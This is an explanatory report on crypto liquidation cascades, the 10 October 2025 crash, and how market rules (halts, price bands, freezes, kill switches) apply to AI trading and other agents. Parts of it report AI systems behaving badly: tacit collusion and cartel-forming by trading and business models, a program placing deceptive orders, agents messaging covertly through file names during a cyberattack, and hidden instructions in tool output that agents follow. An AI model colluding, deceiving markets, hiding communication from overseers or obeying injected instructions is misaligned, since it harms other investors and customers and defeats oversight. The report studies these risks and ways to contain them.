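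Clearing houses, which guarantee trades in traditional markets, also share out losses that their reserves can't cover, but they can settle disputes later through the courts. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) explains that crypto customers are often anonymous and can withdraw their money quickly, so a delay could start a run on the exchange. An automatic rule also means that an exchange doesn't have to improvise, as the London Metal Exchange did in the nickel crisis of March 2022. It suspended trading and cancelled completed trades, which led to lawsuits.

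Exchanges with about 95% of trading in perpetual futures choose whose position to close with a formula that the exchange BitMEX introduced:

priority = percentage profit × leverage

A trader with a 12% profit at ten times leverage scores 120, and one with a 30% profit at three times leverage scores 90. The exchange closes the first trader's whole position before it closes any of the second's.

Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* for ranking traders by leverage alone and cutting positions gradually. If three traders have leverage of 10, 6 and 2, the exchange would reduce the first trader's leverage to 6, then reduce the first two together until it had closed enough. In the simplest case, with one coin and separate collateral for each position, this minimises the exchange's risk from the next price move. The researchers acknowledge the objection that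 traders who have just made large profits may pose little risk anyway.

Chitra proves that no auto-deleveraging rule can fully satisfy three aims at once: keeping the exchange solvent, preserving its future revenue, and treating traders fairly. Chitra's fairest rule takes the same proportion of every winning trader's profit, up to a cap. Two small exchanges, Drift and Paradex, already cut profits proportionally.

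Both groups tested their ideas on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade. On 10 October 2025 it closed about $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, using ADL repeatedly. Chitra estimates that the losing accounts owed about $100 million and that ADL took $45 million to $52 million more profit from the winners than necessary. In a replay of the same data, Chitra and colleagues' best algorithm reduced the excess to $3 million. But a replay can't show how traders would have responded to a different rule.

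The winners' real losses are also hard to judge. Campbell and colleagues cite an analysis by Jia and colleagues, who found that many of the closed short positions did well because Hyperliquid bought them back near the day's lowest prices. ADL did more harm to traders who held a short position to hedge coins they owned. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) explains that closing the short left them exposed to further price falls. Trading firms had feared similar exposure from cancelled trades on 6 May 2010.

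### 10 October 2025

By early October, many traders were betting on higher prices with borrowed money. The funding fee on long positions had risen from about 10% a year to nearly 30%.

On 9 October China tightened its controls on exports of rare earths. At about 15:00 Universal Time (11 a.m. in New York) the next day, President Trump threatened to retaliate. The formal announcement of a 100% tariff on Chinese imports came at 20:50, according to *The Great De-Leveraging*, which Ved wrote for the data firm Coin Metrics. Over the next 40 minutes, exchanges forcibly closed $6.93 billion of positions, including $3.21 billion in the single minute of 21:15, according to Amberdata, another data firm. Amberdata dates the announcement to 14:57 and asks why the cascade took more than five hours to start, but 14:57 was probably only the time of the first threat.

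Liquidity vanished much as it had from the E-mini. On seven exchanges, the bitcoin orders waiting within half a percent of the current price fell from $104 million to $1.2 million. The spread on one bitcoin went from about 24 cents to roughly $300. Some critics accused market makers of withdrawing together on purpose, while others called it ordinary risk control by firms with no duty to stay. Smaller coins, with thinner order books, fell furthest. Amberdata gives these falls for the 14 hours to 03:00:

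| Coin | At the lowest point | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| Ether | 20.1% | 11.6% |
| Solana | 33.0% | 14.9% |
| Dogecoin | 64.7% | 20.5% |
| Aave | 69.5% | 16.1% |

On Binance, the largest exchange, the Cosmos token briefly appeared to drop from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent. Finance Magnates' *Binance Blames "Display Issue" Behind Altcoin Crash to $0* quotes the exchange as saying that some tokens appeared at zero only because it had reduced the number of decimal places it displayed.

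Trading and transfers failed on several exchanges that evening, so arbitrageurs often couldn't close the price gaps between exchanges, and the gaps grew. Once the forced selling eased, arbitrageurs returned and prices converged again. Trump softened the threat that Sunday, but at the time of White's account, bitcoin was still about 13% below its level on the morning of the crash. In 2010 the E-mini had nearly recovered within half an hour, but this time the tariff news had given investors a real reason to sell.

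### How far the sales fed on themselves

Most accounts describe the crash as a chain reaction. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, tested this with Hyperliquid's records of bitcoin trading by estimating how many dollars of further forced selling each dollar triggered:

branching ratio = price fall per dollar of forced selling × forced selling per unit of price fall

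total forced selling = initial forced selling / (1 − branching ratio)

In the example with traders A, B and C, each sale triggers another of about the same size, so the ratio is close to 1. On Hyperliquid it never exceeded about 0.2, so $100 of initial forced selling led to at most about $125 in total. By this measure, most of the forced selling there came from the outside shock.

The ratio is low partly because of a safeguard, Hyperliquid's backstop fund, which absorbed more than 63% of the forced sales without sending them to the order book. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million of $641 million. The estimate also covers only one exchange. Forced sales on Binance lowered prices on Hyperliquid through arbitrage, and the ratio leaves out that feedback, so the chain reaction across the whole market could have been much stronger.

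Garcia Seuma also compared seven cascades since 2022. Neither the amount of leverage beforehand nor the thinness of the order book predicted their severity. A companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), found that the usual statistical warning signs were unreliable too. A regulator therefore couldn't easily limit its restrictions to days that looked dangerous.

### The dispute over Binance's collateral

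Binance accepted a token called USDe as collateral. USDe is meant to be worth a dollar, but it is backed by coins and offsetting short positions instead of cash. During the crash it fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed near 94 cents on the exchange Bybit and 99 cents on Curve. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* explains that Binance valued collateral at its own market prices.

Suppose a trader holds 1,000 USDe as collateral for a $10,000 position that has lost 6%, or $600. If the exchange values each USDe at a dollar, the trader has $400 left. If it values each at 65 cents, only $50 is left and the exchange sells the position. Valuing the USDe using prices from several exchanges would have prevented the sale.

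In January 2026 Star Xu, head of rival exchange OKX, blamed Binance for the whole cascade. As Loke reports in *What Is October 10th?*, Xu argued that Binance had promoted USDe with a 12% yield. Customers used USDe as collateral to borrow dollar tokens, bought more USDe with them and repeated the process, building up hidden leverage. Binance had already rejected a similar rumour two days after the crash. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*, Binance said prices bottomed between 21:20 and 21:21, before USDe's severe fall began at 21:36. In a report published on the day of Xu's accusation, it said about 75% of liquidations on the day of the crash happened before that fall.

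Amberdata's figures support Binance's account of the timing. About 79% of the liquidations Amberdata counted had taken place by 21:30, so the fall in USDe can't have started the cascade. It did cause some of the later liquidations, as Binance accepts, and the exchange paid $283 million to the customers affected. The timing doesn't show whether borrowing against USDe had already made the market more fragile.

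### Why the totals differ

The most commonly cited figure for liquidations in the crash is about $19 billion in 24 hours. It comes from the data site CoinGlass, which counted nearly 1.7 million affected traders, according to CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena's USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. Amberdata counted $9.89 billion on nine exchanges in 14 hours, and Ved reports just over $5 billion for the day.

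The totals differ partly because they cover different hours and exchanges. BitMEX's figures attribute $10.31 billion of the largest total to Hyperliquid alone, so how that exchange is counted matters a lot. Garcia Seuma warns that Hyperliquid's records mark both sides of each forced trade as a liquidation, so adding them up counts every trade twice. Nobody has published a full reconciliation of the totals.

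EconoTimes' *Crypto Liquidations Close Leveraged Positions When Margin Falls Short* (2026) notes that these figures add up the value of the positions closed, so none of them measures what traders lost. Trader A's forced sale at $91 would count as $9,100, although A had lost $900. *Anddd it's Gone* (Cipolaro, 2025) is therefore wrong to describe the $19.2 billion as wealth erased.

### Comparing crypto with the stock market

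US shares fell too. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq had their steepest one-day falls in six months, according to a report by Binance that its competitor MEXC republished, but neither came close to the 7% fall that halts trading. By luck, stock investors also had a weekend-long pause, because regular trading ended 50 minutes before the tariff announcement. Trump had backed down by the time it resumed on Monday.

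The difference is weak evidence for the stock market's rules, because no stock-market halt was triggered that day and the two markets differ in too many other ways, including leverage. A 15% fall costs an investor with twice leverage 30% of their money, and wipes out anyone with ten times leverage who can't add collateral. Crypto exchanges also deal directly with individual investors and may close their positions before they notice. Crypto assets are riskier too. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, found 66 occasions between June 2020 and December 2024 when bitcoin futures fell more than 3% within five minutes, or more than one a month.

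Pham and colleagues also built a simulated market and estimated that a moderate reduction in leverage would lower the share of runs in which the market crashed from 17.6% to 13.6%. Reducing one-sided trading made little difference. The result depends on a language model's assumptions about how traders behave, so it is weak evidence about real markets.

With high leverage, a halt could also leave traders in debt. Suppose an exchange stops trading at $91, just as it is about to sell trader A's coins, and the price elsewhere falls to $85 during the pause. A then owes $500 when trading resumes. Halts would have to cover all the main exchanges at once, and would probably work only alongside lower limits on leverage. Price bands are easier to justify. A band would have prevented Cosmos from trading at a tenth of a cent whatever the cause, although someone would still have had to cover the debts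 left unpaid when it blocked forced sales.

### Changes since the crash

Binance has changed how it values USDe and two similar tokens. Its price index now includes each token's redemption value and sets a minimum price for USDe. Yellow's *Binance under siege* reports that the change took effect on 14 October 2025, a date Binance had set before the crash. According to AMBCrypto, the exchange later said it had also made more use of other exchanges' prices and improved its circuit breakers. By December 2025, several large exchanges had lowered the maximum leverage on some coins and begun to give less credit for risky collateral.

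Each company made these decisions on its own, and none of them creates a trading halt shared across exchanges. Salman Banaei, a former CFTC official, called for a public investigation like the one that followed the Flash Crash of 2010. That would be useful because Binance doesn't publish the account-level records that researchers have for Hyperliquid.

Large liquidation cascades still happen. In the 24 hours to 05:30 on 5 December 2026, exchanges liquidated $3.74 billion of positions and bitcoin fell about 14% to $44,490, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026). The fall was close in size to bitcoin's deepest drop on 10 October 2025, but the liquidations were only about a fifth of CoinGlass's total for that crash. Better safeguards might explain part of the difference, but traders might also have had fewer leveraged positions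 left to close.

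## AI trading agents under existing market rules

HFT programs and the liquidation engines on cryptocurrency exchanges follow rules that people wrote in advance. Some newer trading programs instead send recent prices, news and the owner's instructions to a language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and turn its answer into an order. Small investors can already let these AI agents trade for them.

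The clearest figures come from Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, which began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026. By late September, according to Robinhood (2026), over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, presumably mostly to look up data. The company then announced agents built into its app. Roberts reports that users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). Customers had put more than $250 million into agents' accounts by late October, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep at Robinhood.

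### Slow decisions and shared models

AI trading agents are extremely slow by HFT standards. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed a popular design called TradingAgents, in which several language-model "analysts" and "managers" confer before each trade. A decision took more than four minutes, whereas a few microseconds decide most HFT races. The agents also depend heavily on text. Fourteen of 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed take news as an input.

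HFT firms write their own programs and keep them secret, but thousands of small investors may run the same few language models. Robinhood has made OpenAI's GPT-Luna free until the end of 2026, which gives its customers a reason to choose the same model.

Rules designed for fast programs hardly affect such agents. A speed bump of a few milliseconds makes no difference to a decision that takes four minutes. One order every four minutes is also far below India's registration threshold of 10 orders a second. If each order trades in full, the agent's order-to-trade ratio under the EU formula is zero. The broker's risk checks under Rule 15c3-5 apply, but a small investor's sale of a few hundred shares will pass them. If agents running on one model sold the same share for 400 customers, the Consolidated Audit Trail would record the 400 customers but not the shared model.

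Trading halts and price bands should still work with AI agents, since they respond to prices whatever the cause. Robinhood also limits each agent to the money in a separate account and by default asks the customer to approve every trade, although customers can turn this off.

### How three models trade

To find out what many such agents would do to a market, Wang and Saxena first measured how single models trade. They gave three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. The model always held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. The descriptions differed in the stock, its price change over the last five minutes, whether the position had already lost 3%, and whether they included an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts.

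With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without it, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation too, but often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares.

One real hoax fooled all three models, and another fooled only some of them. In 2000, a fake press release cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes, and all three models sold every time they received a version of it. When given a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, Luna nearly always held, usually replying that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called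 the tweet a hoax. With "the President" in place of his name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases, so it had apparently remembered the hoax rather than judged the claim.

### From single decisions to a crash

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one share with a true value of $100. Each second:

price change = price impact × net shares bought + a small random amount

"Value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price is too low. If someone else sells steadily, the price settles roughly where the two flows match:

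fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which should lower the price by about $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6%. The predicted fall is proportional to the selling rate, so a larger program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes should lower the price by about $9.20, similar to the fall in the crash of 6 May 2010.

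The researchers added up to 800 agents, each with 300 shares. Each agent made one decision every four minutes, at staggered times, with the probabilities measured for one of the models. If 400 agents all sell within four minutes, they sell 500 shares a second, which lowers the price by $6.25 according to the formula. The actual fall was deeper, probably because each agent sold its shares all at once and because sales in this market move the price more when prices are volatile.

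The agents faced three shocks: the false headline, the smaller sell program and the larger one. The table gives the average deepest fall when 400 agents traded like DeepSeek, first without extra rules and then with one rule at a time:

| | False headline | Smaller sell program | Larger sell program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no extra rules | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
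| LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| A second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The headline caused a flash crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and every run with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results for the headline but not for the sell programs. With 400 Gemini agents, the larger program lowered the price by 10.8%. Luna agents added nothing to the program's effect because they did not respond to prices.

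Instructions from the agents' owners could change that. When the researchers gave the agents five investor personalities, including a momentum trader that follows price trends, 400 Luna agents deepened the larger crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

### Which rules helped

The limit up-limit down (LULD) rule did not pause trading in any of the 300 false-headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so even 400 agents lowered the price by only about 2% a minute, which is about the slowest steady fall that reaches LULD's price bands. In the larger crash, LULD paused trading twice per run on average, but the agents still made the fall deeper.

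The automatic freeze worked best. It blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually far within a minute, without waiting for a language model to respond. The hard loss limits, which stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%, prevented the agents from deepening the larger crash. But the headline still caused a crash in 6% of runs because agents sold before they had lost anything.

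Small investors often use stop orders instead, which sell the shares automatically. When these were set at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs because the sales triggered one another, much like the forced sales on cryptocurrency exchanges. A limit that only stops trading leaves the investor with the shares, so it doesn't start this chain of sales.

When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the larger crash deepened to 35.9%. When their decisions were spread out, with each agent having its own decision time of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Splitting each sale into four parts prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

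In calm markets, the freeze needlessly stopped 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour. A looser threshold reduced the average to 1.5.

### From the simulation to real accounts

Stopping the agents does almost no harm in this model because the market hardly depends on them. The value traders always know the true price and never run out of money or leave. On 6 May 2010 the market makers did leave, and a freeze that also blocked AI agents' offers to buy could make such a shortage of buyers worse. The simulation also includes only one company's shares, so nobody can hedge or trade against related shares and funds, and selling cannot spread to them.

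The number of agents that a crash needs is also less alarming in money terms. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash after the headline, which Wang and Saxena point out is only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent held $30,000 of one share, while Robinhood's figures imply an average of less than $2,000 per account:

$250 million / 150,000 accounts ≈ $1,700

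The 1,500 agents would hold $45 million, or about 18% of all the money in those accounts, in a single share. That is unlikely today except perhaps in a share that is briefly very popular. Customers who approve each trade would also respond at different times, spreading the selling over hours. The risk would grow if agents managed much more money and more customers turned approval off.

### When similar traders improve prices

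Similar traders can also make a market more accurate. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate a model's trading into a response to the gap between price and true value, which corrects the price, and everything else, which they treat as error. If each model's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, then for N models:

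variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ²/N + ρ × σ²

Only the first part shrinks as more models trade. In the researchers' tests, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. Ten models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.011, and no number of models could bring it below 0.010.

More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. If this pattern holds, using several suppliers would protect less against shared errors than one might hope. The evidence is limited, though, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so one unusual model could affect six of the pairs.

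Ross and colleagues then let models trade alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90, and the models received a somewhat noisy estimate of it. The more models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When only models traded, the price's average error was $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. The price error rose to between five and seven times what random trading alone produced. Only 42 to 68% of orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

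These results are compatible with the crashes Wang and Saxena report. Similar traders improve prices when each has a sound estimate of the share's value and trades on the difference between that estimate and the price. They do harm when they share false information, or when they react to falling prices and their own losses without estimating value, as DeepSeek did.

In the first of the two markets, the price depends on the average order, so doubling the number of identical agents has no effect on it. In the second, the price depends on the total of all orders, so enough agents can sell more shares than anyone is ready to buy, even when they act on accurate news. When Wang and Saxena reduced the true value by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value. AI agents are therefore most likely to help when they have good information and their orders are small relative to the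 market's depth.

### Bubbles among AI traders

Crashes are only one way for a market to go wrong. In Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, 20 copies of one language model trade a share over 20 rounds, based on a classic experiment with human traders. Each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 units per round with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. The share's value never changes:

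value = average dividend / interest rate = 0.7/0.05 = 14

Ouyang and Sui repeated this with fourteen models and measured the squared distance between price and value. Taking the square root gives the size of a typical error:

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error in price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 106.0 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 7.0 |
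| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Some models formed large bubbles and others priced the share almost perfectly, even among models from the same company. Across the models, the traders expected recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. When two models traded together, the pricing error was usually between the errors each produced alone, but in some pairs it was as large as the worse model's. Bubbles shrank when instructions discouraged the traders' biases and grew when instructions encouraged them.

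The newer Llama and Gemini models did much better than the older ones. They may reason better, but they may also recognise the original experiment, which is famous and dates from 1988, from their training data. Traders also cannot calculate the value of real shares with a simple formula.

Existing rules would do little about a bubble like this. Price bands move up with prices during a slow rise, and the US market-wide circuit breaker responds only to falls, by which time investors have already overpaid.

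### Collusion without agreement

Traders can also harm a market by holding back. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by a tenth of a cent. For simplicity, both pay the final price:

| Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 each | $0.80 | $160 each |
| 300 each | $0.60 | $180 each |
| 450 by one, 300 by the other | $0.75 | $202.50 and $135 |

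If the traders compete, each ends up buying 400 shares. Both would earn more if each bought 300, but then either could gain by secretly buying 450. Human traders might need an agreement to keep to 300.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that programs can learn to limit their trading without any agreement. Their simulated traders used reinforcement learning, repeatedly trying different order sizes and increasingly choosing those that had earned more. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, yet they earned more than they would have by competing.

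The programs came to trade too cautiously in two ways. When there was little random trading, an unusually large price rise was a sign that someone had bought too much. The programs learned to respond by trading aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. When random trading hid such signs, a flaw in how the programs learned had a similar effect. A program that lost money on a large order placed at an unlucky moment seldom tried large orders again, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. A lucky result did not cause the opposite error for long, because the program repeated the order and learned how profitable it usually was. All the programs had this bias, so they all held back.

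Other investors lose from this because prices reflect less of what the informed traders know. In the example, the price ends up 60 cents too low instead of 40. Halts and price bands can't help because they respond only to excessive price moves, and the problem here is that prices move too little. Prosecutors would also struggle, because there was no agreement or intention to prove. A regulator might detect the pattern by simulating the programs together, but no registration system yet requires such simulations.

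The finding comes from programs that learn by trial and error over very many rounds. Language-model agents usually don't learn that way, so the second mechanism in particular may not apply to them. Nobody seems to have demonstrated either mechanism in a real stock market.

### What officials have said

The Bank of England has issued the most detailed warnings. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system, said that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said that AI agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank was also exploring kill switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores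 trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

In November, committee member Jonathan Hall also named collusion and threats to liquidity as dangers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

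The simulations broadly support these concerns about volatility. They also suggest that a kill switch should halt agents' trading but not sell their holdings. Deciding when to use the switch is harder, because in a real crash some agents may be among the few remaining buyers.

US officials have done less. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The proposal dealt with firms that steer customers for their own profit, so it would have done little about many agents selling at once. Wang and Saxena report that a year later, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chair Paul Atkins 13 questions about AI agents at brokers, including some on herding and "correlated trading decisions".

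The SEC doesn't seem to have proposed a rule specifically for AI trading agents. A broker like Robinhood could notice that its customers' agents were all selling the same stock, because it handles all their orders, but Rule 15c3-5 doesn't require it to look for that pattern.

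## Applying the market rules to AI agents outside finance

People also use AI agents to shop, negotiate, write code and book services, and these agents can cause collective failures too. Suppose a million households each have an agent that looks for the cheapest electricity, and on the same day all the agents choose the same supplier. Every agent has served its user well, but the supplier may not have bought enough power for its new customers, and its rivals have paid for power they no longer need.

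One remedy is to change the rules under which agents interact, as exchanges and regulators did for trading algorithms after 2010. Another is to change the tendencies agents get from their training and instructions.

### Rules or dispositions

A rule can work even if nobody understands why a program acts as it does. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared enforced rules with a written instruction in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much to produce of two goods. In the earlier experiment on which they based this market, one version let each firm make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the firms' advantages reversed. The price of each good was:

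price = 100 − total quantity / 2

If the firms compete, each should make about 47 units of the good that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. The price of each good is then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market instead, each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other. The price rises to 70, and each firm earns 1,800 a round, about 356 more, at its customers' expense.

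Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. With no rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion, judged by how far the firms had divided up the goods. A written ban in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement. In the third condition, software watched prices and quantities and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines, then suspension. Severe collusion fell to 5.6%. The reasoning behind the penalties is:

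chance of being caught × penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

With a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty worth about 711 would cancel out a gain of 356.

The ban was only an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that rules work better than training. The software also sent each firm a notice every round about its status and the penalties, and these reminders may explain part of the effect. Even with enforcement, signs of collusion in the average run were close to moderate.

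Training can change such behaviour. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an AI model that formed illegal cartels in a simulated business test, and stopped once its developer left out certain parts of its training. An agent also keeps its dispositions wherever it operates, including places that have no rules. And since a few companies train the models behind most agents, one change could reach millions of them. But some of the training left out in the cartel case was meant to make the model harder to exploit, so removing it may have made the model more vulnerable.

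Shaping agents' dispositions helps less when no single agent is doing anything wrong. Anderson warns that groups of agents often lack the safety properties of their members. Making the electricity agents more honest wouldn't help, because choosing a cheap supplier isn't dishonest. Owners who teach their agents restraint may also lose out to owners who don't, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They cite simulations in which language models shared a fishery or a pasture and usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have used it sustainably.

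The best case is for combining market rules with the alignment of individual agents, because each depends on the other. A trading halt works only if agents stop when told to. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that agents be aligned and reliably interruptible before they can enter a market. They also point out that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive, so without a rule, less safe agents may win customers.

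Rules can also shape an agent's dispositions. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes a simulated trading program that had learned to place deceptive orders. When researchers trained the program against a detector for such orders, it eventually became an honest market maker.

### Three proposals

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their rules for agent markets that are partly or wholly sealed off from the open internet. Reid and colleagues propose market-style controls for platforms where agents from many organisations meet under agreed rules. Kurshan and colleagues wrote about finance, but their layers of supervision could apply elsewhere.

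| Proposal | What to measure | What triggers action | Response | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Frequency of transactions, concentration of resources, rate at which agents create new tools | A breach of risk or volatility thresholds | Higher charges or rate limits for some agents, up to a pause in all non-essential activity | The market's automatic controls, then human overseers |
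| Reid and colleagues | Switching between sellers across marketplaces, and other signs that agents are acting alike | Signs of destabilising feedback | Rate limits or pauses, plus a standing delay on all transactions | The shared platform |
| Kurshan and colleagues | Each model's behaviour, each firm's total exposure, patterns across firms | A breach of preset limits, or a suspicious pattern | Slowing or isolating a model, a halt within the firm, or a human investigation | Software beside the model, the firm, the regulator and independent auditors |

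None of the three proposes a numerical threshold for its circuit breaker, such as the 7% fall that stops US share trading. A US trading halt normally lasts 15 minutes, but Tomašev and colleagues would allow full activity to resume only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it, which could take days.

The layers in Kurshan and colleagues' plan would fill a gap in today's risk checks, which compare a firm's orders only with its own limits. Software running alongside a model could react within milliseconds, but it would observe only that model. If several of a firm's agents each placed part of a deceptive pattern of orders, the firm could detect the pattern by combining their records. If the agents belonged to different firms, only the regulator's software would have data from all of them. Nobody has yet tested the whole system.

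Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents, to discourage floods of offers and requests. They recognise that the tax has drawbacks. In financial markets, the fees that some exchanges charged on every order message reduced liquidity.

### Which market conditions hold elsewhere

The rules for stock markets rely on conditions that are easy to take for granted. This table gives a rough judgement of how far they hold for four other kinds of work:

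| Condition | Shopping | Booking services | Negotiating | Writing code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One price to watch | For identical products | For one date and place | No, terms are often private | No price |
| Few venues | Some large, many small | Some large, many small | No | A few large code libraries |
| Licensed intermediaries | For payment | For payment | Rarely | No |
| Common clock | Within a platform | Within a platform | No | Within a platform |
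| Identified participants | Usually the payer | Usually the customer | Usually the organisations | Often only an account name |
| Deals can be cancelled | Often, at a cost | Often, for a fee | Until the other side acts on them | Code can, leaked data can't |
| Regulator able to halt activity | Not across sellers | Not across providers | No | No |

Shopping and booking come closest to financial trading, mainly because they involve payments, and a payment network is the nearest thing they have to a stockbroker. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which Reid and colleagues report reached Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the buyer's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase. A payment network could therefore count agents' purchases across many shops and, if it had the authority, delay them.

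Code has no price to monitor, so a supervisor would have to watch another signal, such as how quickly agents adopt a new software tool. Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker hides instructions in the output of a popular tool, and within hours agents at dozens of organisations are following them. The library that lists the tool can withdraw it, much as an exchange cancels bad trades, but it can't retrieve data that the agents have already sent out. Other warning signs may be hard to find. For example, Anderson describes agents that exchanged messages through file names during a cyberattack.

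In negotiations, a supervisor usually can't see the terms until the two sides agree, but cancellation is still useful. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that mistakenly lets its agent spend $20,000 on computer equipment, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A waiting period before the deal becomes final would let the company withdraw. Without one, the supplier may already have set aside the equipment or hired subcontractors by the time the company tries to cancel.

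Identity is a problem for all four kinds of work. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. A supervisor who counts agents there could mistake a few owners with many agents for many separate owners.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses registering every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. But the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. An alternative is to make agents legal persons, like companies, with assets that a court could seize. The paper also suggests that agents in fields such as law and finance may need licences, as human professionals do.

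The lack of a regulator may be the hardest gap to fill. Reid and colleagues found that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across platforms, and that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan for one. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if a halt it ordered caused losses.

### When every agent picks the same supplier

Energy retail, which Reid and colleagues mention as an example, is a good test because it meets more of the conditions than most markets. Suppose four suppliers have 250,000 customers each, and every customer has an agent that checks prices once a day and accepts any saving. (These numbers are invented.) Supplier A cuts its price by $1 a month. Within a day, the other 750,000 customers apply to join it. Supplier A can't serve them all and raises its price, so the agents move on to the next cheapest supplier, which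 then raises its price for the same reason.

A trigger based on a price threshold would miss this switch, because the price moved by only $1. Agents can also switch products without any price change. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that an update to one Google model considerably changed which products it bought and made it favour the top row of a page instead of the bottom.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, rewording a product's description also raised its market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points.

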